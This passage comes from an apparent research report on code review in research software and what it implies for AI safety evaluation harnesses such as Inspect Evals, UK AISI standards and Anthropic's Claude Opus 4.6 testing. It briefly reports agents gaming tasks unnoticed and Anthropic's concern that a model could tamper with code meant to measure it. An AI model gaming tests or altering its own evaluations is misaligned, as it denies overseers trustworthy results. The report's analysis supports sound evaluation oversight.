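The 2% includes only checks that people explicitly mentioned, and each account covers a single task, so the figure does not measure what share of code gets reviewed. Someone who accepted a snippet after running it might have opened a pull request a week later without mentioning it. At the time of the survey, most of these respondents used AI through a browser chat window, and habits may have changed as tools that edit and run code themselves have spread.

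These surveys measure different things, so "more than 75% of changes" and "34 of 99 people" can't be averaged, but the contrast is still useful for thinking about evaluators. The professionals who maintain a shared harness may be closer to the projects in the two review surveys, and the subject experts who contribute graders may be closer to the scientists in the broader ones.

Testing seems to have a similar gap between doing the work and organising it. Eisty and colleagues surveyed 131 people about testing, 82% of them RSEs. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, were common, with 116 respondents using them, but only 36 had anyone on their project whose job included dedicated time for testing or quality assurance. Seventy-seven said their project had no documented test requirements, and 53 said it did. Without such requirements, a passing test suite shows that the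 code does what its tests check, but there is no written record of what they should check. The survey used some of the same RSE channels as the study by Malik and colleagues, so the two may share respondents and are not fully independent evidence.

### How far to trust the answers

All the data in the two review surveys are self-reported. People may misremember how their project works or describe its policy instead of its practice, and a core developer may not count the quick fixes that went straight into the main code. Neither research team could calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitations. The first study's data are also old, since its interviews ended before the survey went out at the 2017 workshop.

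The respondents' enthusiasm for code review probably makes coverage look higher than it is across research software. It may also exaggerate the demand for formal processes, because people who enjoy discussing review are more likely to want a better version of it. It doesn't explain the shortage of time as easily, because colleagues who care less about review are unlikely to have more time for it than people who value it and do it every week.

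The biggest limitation of both studies is that they did not count defects. The respondents thought review improved their code, but neither Eisty and Carver nor Malik and colleagues compared projects that review formally with projects that review informally. An expert reading a colleague's change without a checklist might find more than a bored reviewer working through one. Some review comments also don't help. *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2026) studied 164,708 review comments from scientific open-source projects, using a model that classed between 6% and 33% of them as not useful. Finding out whether review reduces defects requires repository studies and experiments rather than opinion surveys.

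### Four predictions for scoring code

If evaluators work the way these developers do, four things should be true of scoring code. All four are inferences by analogy, and some have much better support than others.

The best-supported prediction is that small edits to a scorer by trusted staff will sometimes merge without review. Eisty and Carver's respondents described this exemption directly, and scorers often get small edits, such as a looser text pattern or a new default for a missing answer. The corrected text pattern in *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that small changes to a scorer can carry large risks.

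This prediction is fairly easy to test, at least in public repositories, because platforms such as GitHub record who approved a change before it was merged. It would be wrong if evaluators' repositories blocked all unapproved merges, which any company with ordinary engineering controls could set up. It would also be wrong if the unreviewed changes were mostly documentation.

Evaluators will also rarely have a checklist that makes a particular person responsible for checking that a score measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the code counts crashed runs as harmless. An engineer reviews the change and approves it because the style is good and the tests pass. The engineer assumes that the safety researcher who proposed the metric has checked the denominator. The researcher has never opened the code and assumes that the engineer checked it, so the error gets through even though both did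 what their colleagues expected.

The support for this prediction is less direct. A formal process was the most requested improvement in both surveys, and RSEs wanted checklists and clear responsibility, which suggests that many projects have neither. But evaluators may have more reason than an ordinary research group to use explicit checks, because they know that outsiders will examine their figures. A review template that required a named person to state what each metric counts would be evidence against the prediction.

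People with both domain and coding knowledge are hard to find, so few reviewers will probably understand both the danger being tested and the code that scores it. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, a virologist can tell whether an answer would help an attacker, and an engineer can see that the code shortens answers before the LLM judge reads them. Someone has to combine both kinds of knowledge to realise that the code removes the dangerous part, which usually comes near the end. Separate science and technical reviews would help only if the reviewers talked to each other.

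This shortage of suitable reviewers should affect tests of hacking skill least, because people who understand hacking can usually read code. It should be worse for tests of chemical and biological dangers. Large companies can also hire people whom a university project could never afford, so the prediction is more likely to hold for small evaluators.

The final prediction is that deadlines will shorten review. Time was the most common barrier in both surveys, and McCaslin and colleagues describe intense time pressure in tests of dangerous capabilities. However, this prediction goes furthest beyond the survey evidence, because researchers mostly complained that review competed with their other work all year round, and neither survey asked what happens just before a deadline. A company might instead assign more reviewers as a release approaches, particularly if a wrong figure would be embarrassing.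 If the prediction is right, changes to scoring code shortly before a safety report should get faster approvals and fewer comments than changes of similar size at other times. For private harnesses, probably only the evaluators have the records needed to check this.

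## What code review catches: repository studies, experiments and re-runs of published code

Other researchers have counted defects, which neither survey did. Some searched the histories of open-source projects, where review records are public. Others planted bugs in code and counted how many of them reviewers found. Economists and political scientists have also rerun the code behind published papers, which gives some idea of how many errors there are to catch.

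### Coverage and later bugs in three projects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied three large open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and two pieces of research software, VTK for 3D graphics and ITK for image analysis. All three used Gerrit, a review tool that marks each merged change with the identifier of its review, so the researchers could calculate coverage instead of asking developers to estimate it. They started with five projects but dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% and 14% of those projects' changes to a review.

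| Release | Changes | Changes linked to a review | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 10,163 | 10,003 | 98% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 7,106 | 6,795 | 96% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1,431 | 554 | 39% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 352 | 344 | 98% |

Review coverage differs widely between the two research packages. If reviewers caught half of the result-changing defects in the changes they read, about 51% of such defects would go uncaught in ITK and about 81% in VTK. VTK's true coverage may be higher, because people could have read changes outside Gerrit. Even so, the typical survey answer of "more than 75%" doesn't describe every research project.

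McIntosh and colleagues then asked whether the less-reviewed parts of each project had more bugs later. They counted the bugs that developers fixed in each component (a directory of code) in the six months after a release, identifying the fixes by words such as "bug" and "fix" in the change descriptions. They then used linear regression to relate this count to review coverage and to other factors that tend to go with bugs, such as the component's size, its earlier bugs and the number of people who had changed it only occasionally.

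Higher coverage was associated with fewer later bugs in all four releases, but the link was statistically significant in only two, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. In those two, later bugs were more strongly linked to a component's history than to coverage. Removing coverage from the Qt 5.0.0 model worsened its fit by 9 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models. Removing earlier bugs from the model worsened it by 106 points, and removing occasional contributors worsened it by 49.

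The paper's headline estimate, that low coverage produces components with up to two additional bugs, overstates the effect because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number. They expect a typical Qt 5.0.0 component to have at least one bug if its coverage is below 60%, but the model's prediction is only above zero at that point and doesn't pass one until coverage falls below 6%.

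Coverage also counts a change as reviewed if the reviewer only glanced at it. To test whether review quality mattered, McIntosh and colleagues looked only at components where every change had been reviewed. They excluded VTK because only 8 of its 170 components met that condition. For each remaining component, they calculated the share of changes approved only by their own author, the share reviewed faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share nobody had discussed. Components with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more later bugs in all three remaining releases. Self-approval was significantly associated with later bugs only in Qt 5.0.0, and fast review only in Qt 5.1.0.

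An evaluator who requires approval for every change to a harness would have 100% coverage by this measure, even if nobody read the changes. The share of scoring changes that drew at least one comment from a person would be more informative, and platforms such as GitHub already record it.

### Why the correlation cannot settle the cause

A group of nine Qt components for serial ports had many bugs and coverage of no more than 10%. Developers had built much of it in an incubation area with lax review rules. The lax rules may have let the bugs through, but incubated code is also likely to be new and experimental, and might have had just as many bugs with careful review.

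ITK shows the opposite pattern. The paper's counts imply that 20 of its 125 fully reviewed components had later bugs (16%), compared with 4 of the other 93 (4%). Review is unlikely to have caused the bugs. More plausibly, the busiest parts of ITK got both more reviews and more bug reports. The regression is meant to adjust for differences like this, but it can adjust only for what the researchers measured, and they acknowledge that other factors could have influenced the results. A clean test would randomly assign changes to be reviewed or merged unread, but few serious projects would agree to that.

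Later studies have not removed the doubt. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues extended the work in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015) and found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to software quality. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes other studies in which bugs were more likely when reviewers had less experience or knew the project less well. But *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), which modelled Qt and the Chrome browser, concludes that review measures affect later bugs only indirectly, while a component's earlier bugs have a direct effect.

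These results are also hard to apply to scoring code because the studies count bugs that somebody noticed and fixed after a release. Users of Qt notice when a button stops working, but nobody may notice when a scorer misses harmful outputs, and by this measure the scorer would then have no defects.

### What reviewers comment on

Most defects found in code review make the code harder to understand or change but don't affect what the software visibly does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects from nine industry reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, and about 75% were of this kind. Beller and colleagues (2014) found nearly the same proportion in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made to reviewed code in two projects. In *Expectations, Outcomes,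 and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that people at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected.

At this ratio, about two of every eight review comments on a change to a scorer will concern what the code does. Some of those may be about things other than the reported figure, such as what happens when a file is missing. A long list of comments is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the score.

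The ratio covers only the problems that reviewers found, and nobody knows how many they missed, so it is not a detection rate. Even reviewers who caught every functional bug would report mostly maintainability problems if the author had already removed most of the functional bugs by running the code. In scoring code, the author's test run will expose a scorer that crashes or reports a success rate of 140%, so the bugs that reach the reviewer will mostly be those that print a plausible but wrong number.

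Mäntylä and Lassenius suggest that review may be most valuable for long-lived software, where ease of maintenance matters most. A shared harness that evaluators will use for years benefits in this way. An analysis script written for a single safety report benefits much less, and its author might reasonably conclude that review isn't worth the time. The reason to review such a script is almost entirely to find problems with how it functions, which make up a quarter of review findings.

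Reviewers may also pay less attention to test code. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only about 12% had any human review comments. In the pull requests they modelled, test files got fewer comments than other files, even after controlling for the size of the change and the position of the file. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) also reports that test files get less discussion, and attributes this to review tools that make it hard to move between a test and the code it checks. A harness is testing code, but it is also its team's main product, so it may get more attention than a test file in an ordinary application.

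### How many planted bugs reviewers find

The survival model needs a value for d, the chance that a review catches a defect. Experimenters estimate it by planting defects in code. Project histories can't supply it, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained.

In the second part of their study, Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change of five short Java files. They did not mention that two of the files contained a bug. In one, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount, according to a comment, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. In the other, a missing command doubled the shipping cost for British customers. Like many scoring errors, these bugs let the program run normally and return a believable number.

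Fifty-two people found the discount bug and 50 found the shipping bug. Twenty-six found both, and 30 found neither. About half the participants missed the discount bug even though the correct rule was written just above the faulty line. Someone reviewing a scorer often has less guidance, because the rule for an unusual case may not be written down.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 people, nearly all professional developers, review the code. The experiment mainly tested AI assistance, but some reviews were done without it, and the median review in that group found 50% of the planted problems. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, so this rate doesn't directly measure how often reviewers catch errors that would change a safety result. Logic bugs had the lowest estimated odds of detection,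 but the estimate was too uncertain to show that they are harder to find than other problems.

Reviewers caught somewhat less in an older experiment, *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009). Using shared software, they found about 43% of defects when they read the code in their own way and about 35% when they used a checklist.

| Experiment | What reviewers had to find | Share found |
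|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues | Discount bug | 49% (61% in the first file, 36% in the last) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Shipping bug | 47% (52% in the first file, 43% in the last) |
| Tufano and colleagues | Mixed problems, mostly maintainability | 50% (median) |
| *An Empirical Comparative Study* | Code defects | 43% without a checklist, 35% with one |

These results suggest a d of about 0.35 to 0.6, so the illustrative 0.5 in the survival model is a reasonable middle value. With 75% coverage, about 74% of defects remain if d is 0.35, and 55% remain if d is 0.6. Real reviews could easily catch fewer defects, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task, and in a real project those people can still approve changes.

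The experiments also give some evidence on the model's assumption that reviewers miss things independently. Tufano and colleagues found that people working without AI commented on very different parts of the code. In one example, three reviewers of the same program raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had mentioned. This suggests that a second reviewer does find additional issues, although many of those were probably minor. In the Java experiment, finding one bug made a person neither more nor less likely to find the other. So the misses did not come only from a few careless participants, and a team couldn't have avoided them just by choosing better reviewers.

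Bugs that lie between components are probably harder to catch than these averages suggest. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested 50 people, most of them professional developers. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, people with more working memory were better at finding defects that require connecting separate pieces of code, but working memory made little difference for other defects. Liu's leaderboard errors also spanned separate pieces of code.

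### Order, size, speed and checklists

Thirty-four of 56 participants found the discount bug when it was in the first file of the change, but only 18 of 50 found it when it was in the last, or 64% lower odds. The difference for the shipping bug was smaller and not statistically significant. On average, participants kept the first file on screen for about 8.6 minutes and the last for about 6.1. Yet when the researchers asked whether position had affected their results, most said no.

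GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a reviewer will usually reach a file called "scorer" after those called "config" and "dataset". An author can easily offset this by saying in the description which file to read first, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest.

Longer code also seems to be harder to review, although the evidence is weaker. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the odds of finding a problem were about 87% lower in a set of text utilities (426 to 509 lines) than in a maze generator (75 to 164 lines). But the two programs differed in more than length, and the odds for the longest Java program, a stopwatch, were not significantly different from those for the maze generator.

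McIntosh and colleagues took their speed limit of 200 lines an hour from earlier research that linked faster reviewing to lower-quality software. Carver's advice allows about twice that speed. One of Eisty and Carver's respondents had seen 10,000-line changes, which would each take 50 hours to review at 200 lines an hour. A reviewer who approves such a change within a day or two has almost certainly not read it at that speed.

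The evidence for checklists is weaker than their popularity among research software engineers suggests. The difference between 43% and 35% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that checklists do harm, but it doesn't support the idea that they help either. *An Empirical Comparative Study* also cites two earlier experiments on requirements documents in which people who used a checklist did no better than people who read without one. In one of those experiments, people who read according to a specific scenario found more faults than either of the other groups. *Less is More* (2022) mentions an experiment in which checklists helped guide students through reviews, and notes that few studies have tested checklists in modern code review.

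A checklist for reviewing scoring code, with items such as "check error handling", may therefore achieve little. It might work better to have the reviewer trace a specific case, such as a run that crashes after the model has started an attack, and state how much the code adds to the numerator and the denominator. This is closer to the scenario method, but nobody seems to have tested it on scoring code.

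### Errors in published research code

The damage coding errors do depends on how many errors researchers make, as well as on the share that review catches. The best recent evidence on how often researchers make errors comes from the Institute for Replication, which organises teams to rerun and examine published work. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 110 papers these teams examined, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, all from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code.

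The teams reproduced more than 85% of the published claims by running the original code on the original data. But they also found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages or broken file paths. Many of the errors were in the definition of a variable, and others were in the sample or the statistical model. Code with such an error can still reproduce the published figure exactly, because the error affects every run in the same way.

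A quarter of the papers contained errors, but not all of the errors affected a paper's conclusions. Some were serious. In one case the data contained duplicated observations on a large scale, and in another the variable showing who had received the treatment was mislabelled for many or all observations. Similar errors in an evaluation would include counting retried runs twice or swapping the labels of two models.

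In 23 exercises, teams rewrote a paper's analysis in different statistical software. They found major differences for three papers and minor differences for ten. Three in 23 is the closest thing to a rate of changed results, but it is only a rough guide because teams chose whether to do this. Another team ran the original code in a different version of the same software and got noticeably different estimates. An evaluator who updates a harness's dependencies halfway through a comparison runs a similar risk.

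Brodeur and colleagues believe that 25% is too low, because teams may have missed errors and could not always see all the code. Only about 30% of the papers came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, teams could not have detected an error in cleaning. Similarly, if evaluators publish a scorer's verdicts without the transcripts, outsiders can check the averages but not the verdicts.

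A typical reviewer in the experiments catches half of the bugs. If the teams likewise caught only half of the faulty papers, the true share of faulty papers would be about 50%. They probably caught more than half, because a team worked on its paper for 13 days on average, far longer than any ordinary code review. However, much of that time went into testing whether the results held up under other reasonable choices of method.

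The sample isn't random and could be biased in either direction. Strict sharing rules probably encourage authors to write more careful code. Teams mostly chose which paper to check from a short list, but only 3.6% said they chose a paper because they doubted its main results.

### What journals check

Most of the journals in the sample employ a data editor, who enforces the sharing policy and checks before publication that the code reproduces the results. Brodeur and colleagues attribute part of the high reproduction rate to such policies. In the journals they studied, the proportion of papers with shared files rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment.

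Elsewhere, code often fails even this basic check. Obels and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the main results of 36 Registered Reports, papers whose plans a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data, and succeeded with 21 (58%). In *Why your code doesn't reproduce*, Batinovic and Carlsson (2023) describe the checks the journal *Meta-Psychology* carries out on its own papers and say such checks are still rare.

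A journal's data editor checks whether the code produces the published number, not whether the number is right, so a paper can pass the check and still contain a coding error. Similarly, an evaluator who reruns a harness and gets the same score has ruled out a copying mistake but not a faulty denominator.

In some scientific communities, people read the code itself. For example, rOpenSci volunteers review packages that researchers have written in the programming language R. This would be a closer parallel to reviewing a shared harness, but no known study counts how many result-changing defects those reviewers have caught.

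### Applying these numbers to a harness

The detection rates probably carry over best to small mistakes within one file, such as a wrong boundary or a missing default. A scorer that leaves out scores exactly at the pass mark is much like a discount rule that leaves out level 2, and the mistake is no easier to spot in AI evaluation code. A team could reasonably expect one attentive reviewer to catch about half of these mistakes.

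For other defects, the experiments could overstate or understate how often reviewers would catch them. Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, but a reviewer of a biological-weapons test may need to know some biology, which would make defects harder to find. However, the participants were reading unfamiliar code written by strangers, while the people who maintain a harness know it well, can run it on real outputs and can ask the author what a line is for.

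The 25% from economics and political science is harder to apply to safety reports because it is a rate per paper, which depends on how much code a paper contains and how much of it is new. A safety report that uses a mature harness for everything except a few lines of configuration should have fewer new errors than a paper with its own analysis scripts. A report that needs a new scorer for each dangerous ability may have more. Multiplying the 25% by a survival rate from the review model would also be a mistake, because it already counts only the errors that remained after any checking by the researchers and their journals.

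The replication teams found the errors in these papers because the journals had required the authors to publish their files. If an evaluator keeps its scoring code private, outsiders can't look for errors that its own reviewers missed unless the evaluator gives them access.

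## How safety evaluation code is written and checked

AI companies keep much of their scoring code private, so outsiders must infer from safety reports how the companies check it. Inspect Evals, the shared collection of evaluation code that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2024, is easier to study because its maintainers publish the code and the rules for changing it.

### How volunteers added evaluations

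The institute started Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection is separate from Inspect, the framework it runs on. Jay, its head of technology and standards, wrote in a forum comment that different teams run the two.

In a funding request from September 2025, Arcadia Impact listed the UK institute, its US counterpart and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, among the collection's users. Some used it to check that their infrastructure worked before a testing exercise, or to make sense of unusual results during one. An error in the collection could therefore mislead testers even if none of the collection's scores appeared in the final report.

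Most contributors port an existing evaluation, which means rewriting a published benchmark so that it runs on Inspect. Abbas and colleagues describe how volunteers did this in the project's first months. The maintainers grouped them into five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Before writing code, each volunteer drafted a plan for what the evaluation would cover, how it would score outputs and how the volunteer would verify it. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. The volunteer then opened a draft pull request, which the manager and a peer also reviewed, and finally submitted the code with a report of test results. Volunteers also worked in pairs and checked each other's code on part of the data.

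This process is more organised than the one many respondents described in the research-software surveys. The plan is particularly useful because it gives a reviewer a written rule to compare with the scorer. A reviewer may still overlook a mismatch, as about half did with the discount bug in the Java experiment.

Contributors also had to write unit tests for any custom scorer or tool, and an automated system ran the tests on every contribution. People who contributed outside a cohort followed a written guide instead of working with a project manager, but the maintainers still reviewed their code.

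### Checking a port against the original

Unlike most research software, a port can be checked against an older program that should give the same answer. Abbas and colleagues required contributors to run frontier models on the new version and get within 5% of the original's results. Contributors had to investigate larger differences, which were fairly common because benchmark authors tend not to publish every setting they used.

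Running a large benchmark on a frontier model is expensive. The maintainers asked for a full run where feasible, but contributors often tested a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that using subsets adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

The noise can be large compared with the 5% tolerance. Suppose the original's score is exactly 50%, the tolerance is five percentage points, and a contributor runs 100 randomly chosen questions. A correct port will fall outside the tolerance by chance roughly three times in ten, and a faulty port that scores eight points too low on average will fall inside it about as often.

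Errors in rare cases are even harder to catch. If a scorer mishandles 5 tasks out of 500, a 10% sample has about a 59% chance of containing none of them. Running all 500 wouldn't solve the problem, because five wrong verdicts change the score by at most one percentage point, which is well within the tolerance. The comparison is good at catching a badly broken port but much less useful for finding a mistake in an unusual case, which may be the case that matters in a test of dangerous behaviour.

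The original code can also be wrong. Abbas and colleagues list "buggy reference implementations" among the obstacles they met. Suppose the original code counts crashed runs as failures and reports a score of 40%, when correct handling would give 50%. A volunteer who copies the mistake will match the published score and pass, while one who handles crashes correctly will get a score ten points higher and have to explain the difference.

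A correct port will attract more suspicion than one that copies the original's bug. The investigation may well uncover the bug, but a volunteer who knows that unpublished settings often cause mismatched scores could easily blame those settings instead, or adjust the port until the numbers agree.

Other projects use the same kind of check. Under the guidelines for lm-evaluation-harness, the open-source harness whose fixed answer list misclassified thousands of BBQ items, anyone contributing a task is asked to test it on a publicly available model and compare the results with published ones.

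On tasks that take many steps, an AI agent may fail every sample that the contributor can afford to run, leaving no useful score to compare. In those cases, Abbas and colleagues required contributors to check the logs for obvious, fixable causes. They also noted that having to repeat manual tests whenever the code changed was a substantial burden on contributors. A team short of time will be tempted to skip retesting after a small edit.

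### A shortage of reviewers

By September 2025 the collection held more than 90 evaluations, and reviewing pull requests took up a growing share of the maintainers' time. Arcadia Impact had asked the UK institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. Because of budget limits and a new tax requirement, Arcadia received funding for 1.2.

The maintainers aimed to respond to pull requests and bug reports within three days. They estimated that they needed at least 68 engineering hours to meet their targets more than 80% of the time, but expected to have fewer than 45. They warned that without more money, unreviewed changes and unfixed bugs would probably pile up. Donors then gave Arcadia Impact the $50,000 it had requested to cover about three full-time staff until November.

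One contributor wrote that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Another wrote that maintainers had reviewed five of six pull requests within three business days and tested the changes themselves. Arcadia Impact had requested these statements to support its application, so they are probably more positive than a neutral sample would be. But they suggest that a small team can review well as long as it has the time.

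Users were less confident in the code the team had inherited. Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations, then collected feedback from six staff at the UK institute and two at its US counterpart. Users reported that they didn't fully trust the implementations and ran their own checks, which duplicated effort. The problems included crashes and silent failures, such as badly configured tools and agents that gamed a task without anyone noticing. Arcadia Impact explained that many benchmark authors never expected anyone to use their code in high-stakes testing before a model's release, and had little incentive to test it thoroughly.

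These extra checks are a second layer of review that coverage figures for the collection would not include. They help the organisation that runs them, but other users benefit only if it reports what it finds.

### From a shared collection to a register

By early 2026 the maintainers had made the process for new evaluations more demanding. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required each submission to include a summary of a quality review, an analysis of transcripts, and a report on whether the evaluation's name, data and scoring were valid. Contributors could have an AI agent draft these documents. A human maintainer then reviewed the code and merged it once satisfied that it was correct and well written.

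The test runs, however, had become smaller. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, says to run the whole dataset or spend $5 per model, whichever is cheaper. It sets a minimum of 20 samples for finding errors and tells contributors who can't afford that many to ask the maintainers for help. With 20 right-or-wrong samples and a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. A run that small can show that an evaluation works at all, but it can't confirm a match within 5%.

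On 8 May 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds the evaluation to a public register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. The package held more than 120 evaluations, and because different evaluations needed different versions of the same outside software, it had become difficult to keep them all stable and the package easy to install. The maintainers also concluded that only thorough quality checks could guarantee reliable evaluations, but that requiring them for every submission created too much friction and didn't scale.

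| | New evaluations just before the change | New evaluations since 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code is | In the shared collection | In the author's own repository |
| Guidelines on scoring and validity | Required | Published but optional |
| Review of the scorer | A validity report, then a human maintainer | An automated check that a scorer exists |
| What can block a submission | A maintainer who is not satisfied with the code | A wrong format, a duplicate, code that cannot run, an inaccurate description or a security risk |

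According to the Inspect Evals guide to its register, an AI reviewer confirms that each task has a dataset and a scorer, and that the title and description match what the code does. This might catch a test that measures something quite different from what its author claims. It probably wouldn't catch a wrong default for missing answers, because authors rarely describe defaults in a two-line summary. Maintainers can also override the reviewer's objections.

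Each entry in the register points to one exact version of the code, so users know what they are running and can trace errors more easily. Authors have to open a pull request to list a newer version. The project also plans to show how well each evaluation meets its guidelines and may later set minimum standards for entry.

Some new evaluations will still be reviewed, because some authors have careful colleagues. But the amount of review now depends on each author, and a user can't tell from the listing alone how much an evaluation received. New code is in separate places, as it was before Allaire announced the collection, but this time anyone can read it.

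The older evaluations stayed in the collection, where the rules for changing them are stricter. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks for unit tests of any non-trivial change to the logic and a trial run on a few samples. An automated review comes first, then a human review. Contributors should also raise an evaluation's version number if a change could affect its results. The version number makes it easier to identify published scores that came from faulty code, if the people who published them recorded it.

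The project has since limited who can propose changes. According to the notes for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released in September, it accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance, and its maintainer is Generality Labs, a London nonprofit. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, has the same notice. Neither release gives a reason for the restriction, though it would reduce the number of changes a small team has to review.

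Anyone else who finds a fault can report it but must upload logs that demonstrate it. The logs will help the maintainers judge how serious the problem is. The requirement makes reporting harder for someone who spots a wrong line by reading the code, since that person must now run the evaluation to produce an example.

### The UK institute's rules for its own tests

The UK institute also runs evaluations that it does not publish. For one of these collections, on AI systems that act autonomously, it has published what outside developers must do before it will accept their code. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires unit tests for custom scorers and tools, and scoring that needs no manual steps. The developer opens a pull request in a private copy of the repository and invites a reviewer from the institute, who must approve the evaluation before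 the institute adds it to its own collection.

If followed, this rule prevents new evaluations from being merged unread, but Black and colleagues do not specify what the reviewer should check. In the survival model, the rule sets coverage of new submissions to 100%, while d, the chance that a reviewer catches a defect, still depends on the reviewer. Black and colleagues also don't describe how the institute reviews later edits, which become its responsibility when it takes over maintenance.

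Developers must also show that a frontier model or a human can complete at least one sample in each category, and must read logs for faults that could make a model underperform. These checks protect against scorers that are too strict, which in a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look less dangerous than it is. However, a scorer that accepts every answer would pass them. Catching that error would require unit tests with wrong answers, and the standard leaves the content of unit tests largely to the developer.

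Black and colleagues recommend, but do not require, consulting an expert in the relevant field. They want the expert to explain how a specialist would do the task, so that the test isn't harder or easier than the real work. They do not ask the expert to look at how the code scores the task.

UK AISI released a broader guide, the Engineering Playbook, on 18 June 2026. The announcement, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, divides the work into five layers: the testing framework, the isolation of untrusted code, connections to model providers, the platform that researchers work on, and the computing power for large models. It doesn't mention code review, but it is a short overview of a much longer guide, so the omission is weak evidence of what the institute expects of reviewers.

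The announcement shows that several evaluators now depend on the same code. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test code

Anthropic has described one way in which code can enter a harness without anybody fully understanding it. In February 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff had used the model extensively, through the company's programming agent Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

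Anthropic was mainly concerned that a model with harmful goals could tamper with the code meant to measure it. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own and had found no evidence of such goals in this model. But it warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

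Part of this reasoning could be circular. Anthropic looked for harmful goals partly by running evaluations, and it did not specify which evaluations the model had helped to debug. If they included the tests for harmful goals, the reassuring result would depend on code the model had worked on. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because the company also relied on reports from people using the model and on tests by outside organisations.

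The argument about goals also leaves out ordinary mistakes. A model with no harmful intentions can still divide by the wrong number, as an engineer can. It may also find bugs that the engineer missed, so its help could have made the harness more accurate overall. The danger is merging a fix that nobody has checked, especially one that removes an unexpected result.

Smaller teams may be more exposed to this. zihaoliu argues in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that safety researchers with little software training now use AI to write their experiments, and that a bug in an evaluation script can make a model look aligned when it isn't. This is one author's opinion, but it fits the survey accounts of how scientists check AI-written code.

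Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use coding agents, but its written rules require a human to review and test all production code the agents write before submitting it. A contributor can still approve code without understanding it, but at least one person has to take responsibility for it before the maintainers see it.

### Who reviews a company's safety figures

At Anthropic, the teams responsible for biology, hacking and AI autonomy test the model and write up their findings. The separate Alignment Stress Testing team then reviews and criticises their report. The report and the critique go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, who decide which safety level applies. The stress testers also comment on the final version.

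Anthropic describes this as a review of the report and doesn't mention whether anyone in the process reads the scoring code. Engineers may still routinely review every change to the harness and see no reason to mention it in a document of more than 200 pages, and the stress testers may have opened the code while checking a claim.

A critic who reads only the report can ask why a score fell or whether a threshold makes sense, but couldn't discover a truncation bug, because the report would contain only the resulting percentage.

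As a precaution, Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different points in training and used the scores of whichever version did best. This protects against judging the model by an unusually weak version. It doesn't protect against a faulty scorer that rejects correct answers from every version, because then even the highest score will be too low.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 had reached the company's next threshold for autonomous AI research, because the model's scores had roughly reached the limits set for ruling that threshold out. None of the employees surveyed ended up saying that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. A bug in the scoring code would have had less effect on this decision than on one based mainly on scores, but staff opinions can also be wrong.

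METR examined some of those weaknesses when it reviewed a related document, in which Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 employees had at first answered that the model could already do the job or probably could soon. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It recommended more rigorous tests of the model's abilities. If companies take that advice, their safety claims will again depend more heavily on scoring code.

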